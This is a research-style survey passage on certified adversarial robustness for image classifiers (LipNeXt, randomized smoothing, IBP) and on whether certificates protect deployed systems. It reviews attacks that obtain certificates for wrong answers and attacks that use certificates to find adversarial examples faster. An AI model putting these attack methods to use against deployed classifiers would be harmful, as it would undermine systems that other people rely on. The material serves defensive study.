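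These operations are simple enough to scale. The largest LipNeXt networks have 2 billion parameters, compared with 86 million for the best earlier network of this kind on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained one such network for an ℓ2 radius of 1, where it certifies 22.4% of ImageNet, compared with the previous best of 14.2%, and has a clean accuracy of 41.0%. Another, trained for a radius of 36/255 (0.141), certifies 41.2% and has a clean accuracy of 57.0%. The previous best at that radius was 40.7%, achieved with additional generated training images.

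Certified accuracy rises slowly with model size. Going from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 1.3 percentage points at radius 1 and 0.9 at radius 36/255. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making a narrower network four times as deep raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

### Comparing the methods

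Both accuracies in each row of the table are for the same network. Parameter counts below 20 million are approximate, as is the count for Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50. A "sampled" certificate has a failure probability of at most 0.001. A "deterministic" certificate involves no sampling, although rounding errors may still affect it.

| Method | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Parameters | Guarantee |
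|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% | 17 million | deterministic |
| Smoothing with TRADES (Blum and colleagues) | ℓ∞, 2/255 (from ℓ2, 0.435) | 78.8% | 62.6% | 1.7 million | sampled |
| SmoothAdv, extra data allowed (Salman and colleagues) | ℓ∞, 2/255 (from ℓ2, 0.435) | 86.2% | 68.2% | 1.7 million | sampled |
| IBP (CTBench) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 48.5% | 35.3% | 17 million | deterministic |
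| LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | ℓ2, 0.424 | 81.5% | 45.9% | 64 million | deterministic |
| LipNeXt with generated images (Hu and colleagues) | ℓ2, 0.424 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 512 million | deterministic |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.25 (Cohen and colleagues) | ℓ2, 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 26 million | sampled |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 (Cohen and colleagues) | ℓ2, 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 26 million | sampled |
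| LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | ℓ2, 0.141 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 2 billion | deterministic |
| LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | ℓ2, 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 2 billion | deterministic |

The two ImageNet results at radius 1.0 are comparable because they use the same norm. Smoothing had higher clean and certified accuracy in 2019 than LipNeXt has in 2026, and current smoothing methods certify more than 50% at this radius. Smoothing also leads at small radii, since its 49% at radius 0.5 is above LipNeXt's 41.2% at 0.141, and certified accuracy never falls as the radius shrinks. LipNeXt's advantage is that it certifies an image in one run without sampling error. Parameter counts are a poor guide to how much compute certification takes, since Cohen and colleagues run their much smaller network 100,000 times for each image.

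On CIFAR-10, smoothing achieves higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt when neither uses extra training data. Blum and colleagues' smoothed classifier reaches 62.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, while LipNeXt reaches 45.9% at the slightly smaller radius of 0.424. A larger LipNeXt network reaches 55.8%, but it also trained on generated images, so comparing it with the smoothed classifier would favour LipNeXt.

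AD-CERT and Blum and colleagues' smoothed classifier face the same ℓ∞ attacker and use no extra data, so their accuracies can be compared too. However, smoothing has to prove robustness to a much larger set of perturbations for its ℓ∞ result, and AD-CERT is six years newer. Against an attacker with an ℓ2 limit, AD-CERT's certificate guarantees a radius of only 0.008, compared with 0.435 for smoothing.

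Radii from different norms should not be ranked by size. LipNeXt's 36/255 is a larger number than IBP's 8/255, but it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, a change of that length moves each colour value by less than a tenth of one brightness step.

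## Whether a certified radius protects a deployed system

When researchers measure certified accuracy, they know the correct label of every test image and start from the unaltered version. The operator of a deployed system does not know the correct label, and someone may already have changed the input. The system can certify only its own prediction for the input it receives. Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates therefore provide much less security than most users would expect.

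A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of class, which is not always the nearest error. Suppose an attacker has already made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A certificate for that image proves that small changes will not alter the wrong answer, and the nearest different class may be the correct one. In an extreme case, a smoothed classifier returns the same class for every input, with a vote share of 75%. With σ = 0.5, it would certify a radius of 0.34 everywhere and still be useless. Certified accuracy would reveal this, but computing it requires labels that the operator doesn't have.

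Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They argue that attackers can exploit certificates, and that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other precautions.

### Certificates for attacked images

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that an attacker can obtain large certificates for wrong answers. Their attack searches for an altered image that the classifier both misclassifies and certifies. The alteration is not confined to a norm ball and has a large Euclidean length, but it is hard to notice because the attack lightens and darkens parts of the image smoothly, with penalties on abrupt changes and colour shifts.

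Against smoothed classifiers, the stronger form of the attack succeeded on every image for which the classifier had not abstained. The table gives the average certified radii before and after the attack:

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
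| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

These results suggest that expecting adversarial examples to have smaller certificates is a poor heuristic. Cullen and colleagues mention the idea, which is based on such examples tending to lie near a boundary between classes, but they say it has no theoretical support. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger radii at every noise level. On ImageNet, they had smaller radii at the two higher noise levels, but the attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes, so a fuller search might have reduced the difference.

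Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. On average, the eight larger networks correctly classified and certified 28.8% of the original images, but misclassified and certified 32.7% of the images after the attack.

The certificates are still true. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that a single counterexample inside a certified radius would disprove a certificate, but the attacked images lie outside the certified balls of the original images. Ghiasi and colleagues themselves describe the certificates as "technically correct".

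### How far a certified attack has to move

A short argument limits what such attacks can do. Let x be the original input, x′ the version that the system receives, R the certified radius at x′ and g the classifier. Then

‖x − x′‖ < R implies g(x) = g(x′), and therefore

g(x) ≠ g(x′) implies ‖x − x′‖ ≥ R.

The first line applies the certificate at x′ to the original input. The second line follows from the first, so an attack that changed the prediction must have moved the input at least as far as the certified radius at x′.

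Suppose a system receives a photograph of a swan, labels it "hook" and certifies a radius of 0.5. If an attacker had moved the image by only 0.3, the original would lie inside the certified ball, so the classifier would have labelled it "hook" even without the attack. If the classifier labelled the original correctly, the attacker must have moved it by at least 0.5.

If attackers can move an input by less than ε, an operator can have the system answer only when the certified radius of the input it receives is at least ε. Barring sampling or rounding errors, every answer is then the one the classifier would have given for the original input, so attackers can get a wrong answer only where the classifier would have misclassified the original.

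Attackers can still make the system refuse to answer by pushing an input's radius below ε, but smoothing limits this too. Moving an input lowers its exact smoothing radius by at most the distance moved, so an attacker limited to distance ε cannot force a refusal if the original radius was at least 2ε. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 46% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. Against attackers limited to 0.5, it would answer correctly on at least 37% of images and either answer correctly or refuse on a further 9%.

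Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant as long as an attacker stays within the certified ball. But the operator does not know how far an attacker moved the input, so ε is an assumption. The operator also does not know whether the classifier labelled the original input correctly.

Two certified balls with different classes cannot overlap, so their centres must be at least the sum of the two radii apart, but this minimum distance can be very small. In one example from Ghiasi and colleagues, the classifier certified a radius of 0.13 for the original ImageNet photograph and 0.24 for the misclassified version, so the two images must be at least 0.37 apart. A change of that length, spread evenly over a 224×224 photograph, alters each colour value by about a quarter of one brightness step. An attacker can go far beyond the certified radius without making a visible change.

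### Whether certificates help attackers

An attacker can use certificates to narrow the search for adversarial examples. The certificate for the original input rules out the ball around it, and a certificate for an adversarial example shows how far the attacker can move that example toward the original while keeping the wrong label. *Et Tu Certifications*, an earlier paper by Cullen and colleagues, tested an attack that uses this information against smoothed classifiers. The table compares it with PGD at σ = 0.5. All figures except the success rates cover successful attacks only.

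| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median ℓ2 length | Excess over certified radius | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | with certificates | 90% | 2.02 | 82% | 0.34 |
| MNIST | PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 96% | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | with certificates | 91% | 0.83 | 56% | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% | 2.17 |
| ImageNet | with certificates | 63% | 1.14 | 127% | 4.49 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% | 51.46 |

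On MNIST and CIFAR-10, using certificates made the attack several times faster and the perturbations 7–10% smaller. On ImageNet, the perturbations were little more than half the size of those found without certificates, but the attack succeeded on fewer images, which may have been easier to attack.

Defenders can also use the attack to see how much room there is for a better certificate, because the size of every successful perturbation is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest change of class. On the CIFAR-10 images in the table, that distance is typically no more than 1.56 times the certified radius.

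*Et Tu Certifications* recommends keeping certificates and vote shares confidential, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate the radius. This would make attacks harder for outsiders who can only send inputs and read the predictions, but not for white-box attackers, who can compute the certificates themselves. Publishing a certificate does not reduce the certified radius.

Cullen and colleagues also suggest that using certification may itself compromise security. These experiments do not show that, because they compare attacks with and without certificates on the same smoothed classifiers and do not compare a smoothed classifier with an ordinary one. The evidence supports withholding the radii, but not avoiding smoothing.

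### Changes that norm balls leave out

The argument about distance helps only if attackers have a reason to keep their changes small in the chosen norm. Cullen and colleagues point out that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. If a 28×28 MNIST image has a sharp vertical edge from top to bottom, shifting it sideways by one pixel can turn 28 pixels from black to white. The image looks almost the same, but the change has an ℓ∞ size of 1.0 and a Euclidean length of √28, about 5.3. Researchers usually certify MNIST networks for ℓ∞ radii of 0.4 or less.

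A patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, is clearly visible but may not look suspicious. A 10×10-pixel patch covers 0.2% of a 224×224 photograph, but if it turns black pixels white, it changes the image by a Euclidean distance of √300, or about 17.3. Smoothing with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above 3.81, so its guarantee does not cover this change.

Other certificates cover some of these changes directly. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) describes one that protects against patches by counting the prediction from each separate piece of an image as a vote. If the pieces form a square grid and the patch is no larger than one piece, it can change at most four votes. Each changed vote can reduce the winning class's lead by two, so a lead of nine votes is safe whatever the patch looks like. Cullen and colleagues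 also mention certificates for sequences, which limit the number of edits an attacker may make instead of the size of a change.

The direction of the attack matters for edits. The two-line argument relies on distance being the same in both directions, but inserting a word is not the same as deleting one. If attackers can insert words, the certificate for the text the system receives has to cover deletions, because deleting the inserted words restores the original. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the set of possible originals the inverse ball.

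### Changes that should alter the decision

A norm ball can also be so large that it includes images of a different object. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used the term invariance-based adversarial examples for images in which a small change alters the object shown but not the classifier's prediction.

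Researchers used an automated search to make each of 100 MNIST test images resemble a different digit without changing any pixel by more than ε. One of them also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a digit other than the original. With ε = 0.4, 37% of the automated alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

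They then tested a network trained by Zhang and colleagues with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the automated examples, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the new human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The certificates were valid and the network's predictions stayed constant as certified, but they were wrong for many of these images because the correct label had changed.

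Training for robustness made this problem worse. With ε = 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the examples whose human label had changed, while an adversarially trained network agreed on none.

Choosing a better radius would not fully solve the problem, because some images are closer than others to a real change of class. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph in which a change of Euclidean length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. Random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A classifier that ignores every change of that size will not recognise the pineapple, while one that certifies only a smaller radius may still be vulnerable to harmless-looking noise.

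They also prove that finding a distance measure that always agrees with human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because with such a measure one could label any new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

How much this matters depends on the dataset. The largest ImageNet radii in the smoothing results, about 3, are far below 19, although a change smaller than 19 can hide a small object. But on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks within 8/255, a standard radius for certified training, left about one image in ten no longer fitting its label.

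### Radii for image matching

Cullen and colleagues note that a radius of 2 means little unless we know how far apart the inputs in a dataset usually are. Two applied studies from 2026 show how much the meaning of a radius depends on the task.

Perceptual hashes are short codes that are similar for images that look alike. Online platforms use them to recognise new uploads of known harmful or copyrighted images. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied smoothing to the decision whether two images match, and slightly altered each reference image before publication to make it easier to match. For eight hashes, they certified an average ℓ2 radius of about 0.3. No change to an upload within its certified radius can turn a match into a non-match.

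That is a very small ball for a 512×512 colour image, which has 786,432 colour values. Changing 1% of them by a single brightness step moves the image outside the ball. The sampling settings also largely determine the certified radius. With σ = 0.1 and 5,000 noisy copies, it cannot exceed 0.2993, and seven of the eight hashes have exactly this average.

Attacks suggest that the hashes are much more robust than the certificates prove. When white-box attackers could make changes of length 40, more than 100 times the certified radius, they evaded matching in 0.09% of cases on average. At length 180, they succeeded in 30.8%. A stronger attack might succeed more often at both lengths.

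The hash C-PDQ is a real example of the constant classifier. In these tests it matched every pair of unrelated images, yet its average certified radius was also 0.2993. An attacker cannot evade a system that calls everything a match, but such a system is useless for finding copies.

The certificates also don't cover the edits that someone might try first, such as cropping and rotation. The defence made a hash called SSCD more robust to the attacks that the certificate covers, but it also raised the share of lightly edited copies that escaped detection from 0.5% to 23.6%, mainly because of crops and rotations.

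### Radii for network traffic

Li studied intrusion detection, in which a classifier decides whether a network connection is normal or part of an attack. Li used two language models, each with 8 billion parameters, that read a connection's features as text. An attacker can directly set some features, such as packet sizes, but not others, such as the number of bytes that the remote server sends back. Li therefore added noise only to the features that an attacker can set directly, which numbered between 14 and 27 across the three datasets.

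This fits the threat better than a ball over all features, and it makes the conversion between norms less wasteful. A certificate needs an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19, to cover an attacker who changes each of 14 features by up to 0.05. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, the same ℓ∞ limit would require a radius of 2.77. The models correctly classified and certified between 55% and 100% of the test connections at the required radius, depending on the model and dataset. Each test set had only 120 to 168 connections.

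The radius is harder to interpret for features that cannot change gradually. Li represents a TCP flag, which marks events such as the start or end of a connection, as 1 when on and 0 when off, so switching one flag is a change of length 1. With σ = 0.25 and 200 noisy copies, the largest possible radius is 0.46, so no certificate covers an attacker who switches even one flag, although Li lists flags among the features that attackers control.

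No change inside the ball can switch a flag, so Li calls the certificate conservative for flags. But an attacker has no reason to change a flag by less than a full step. With σ = 1.0, the largest possible radius rises to 1.83, enough to cover three switched flags. One model's median certified radius reached that limit on one dataset. The other model's median on another dataset was 0.96, just short of covering a single switch.

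Distances between categories can be arbitrary. One dataset has 66 types of network service, which Li numbers and scales so that consecutive services are about 0.015 apart. A radius of 0.1 therefore covers replacing a service with one numbered nearby but not with one at the other end of the list, even if the numbering is unrelated to how similar the services are.

The certificate also assumes that the other features stay fixed. Li leaves out features that attackers can influence only indirectly, such as average traffic rates, because changing them takes sustained effort. The certificate therefore does not cover an attacker who makes that effort.

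### What certifiers promise

Researchers who build certificates often state these limits. Boopathy and colleagues write that certified defences are "not truly certified" unless someone runs a verifier on each new input. Sun and colleagues state that their certificate for image matching does not cover arbitrary edits. Li warns against treating an ℓ2 certificate as full protection against an ℓ∞ attacker.

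Cullen and colleagues are more concerned about readers who see only the word "certified". They consider the objection that partial protection is still an improvement, but predict that a false sense of security could lead people to neglect other defences. They compare certificates with privacy guarantees, where researchers have begun to study what users expect, and call for similar work on certificates.

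They also argue that a certificate currently gives an operator reliable information only when it is missing. But if there is good reason to believe that attackers cannot exceed some ε, a certificate of at least that size shows that they have not changed the answer. A missing certificate is also poor evidence of an attack, since the larger CROWN-IBP networks that Ghiasi and colleagues tested failed to give a correct, certified answer on about 71% of unaltered images.

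Operators who control how inputs reach the system may have good reason to assume a limit on the ℓ2 size of perturbations, for example when the only expected disturbance is sensor noise of known size. But someone who uploads an image to a public platform can crop, rotate or partly cover it, and no ℓ2 limit describes what they will do.
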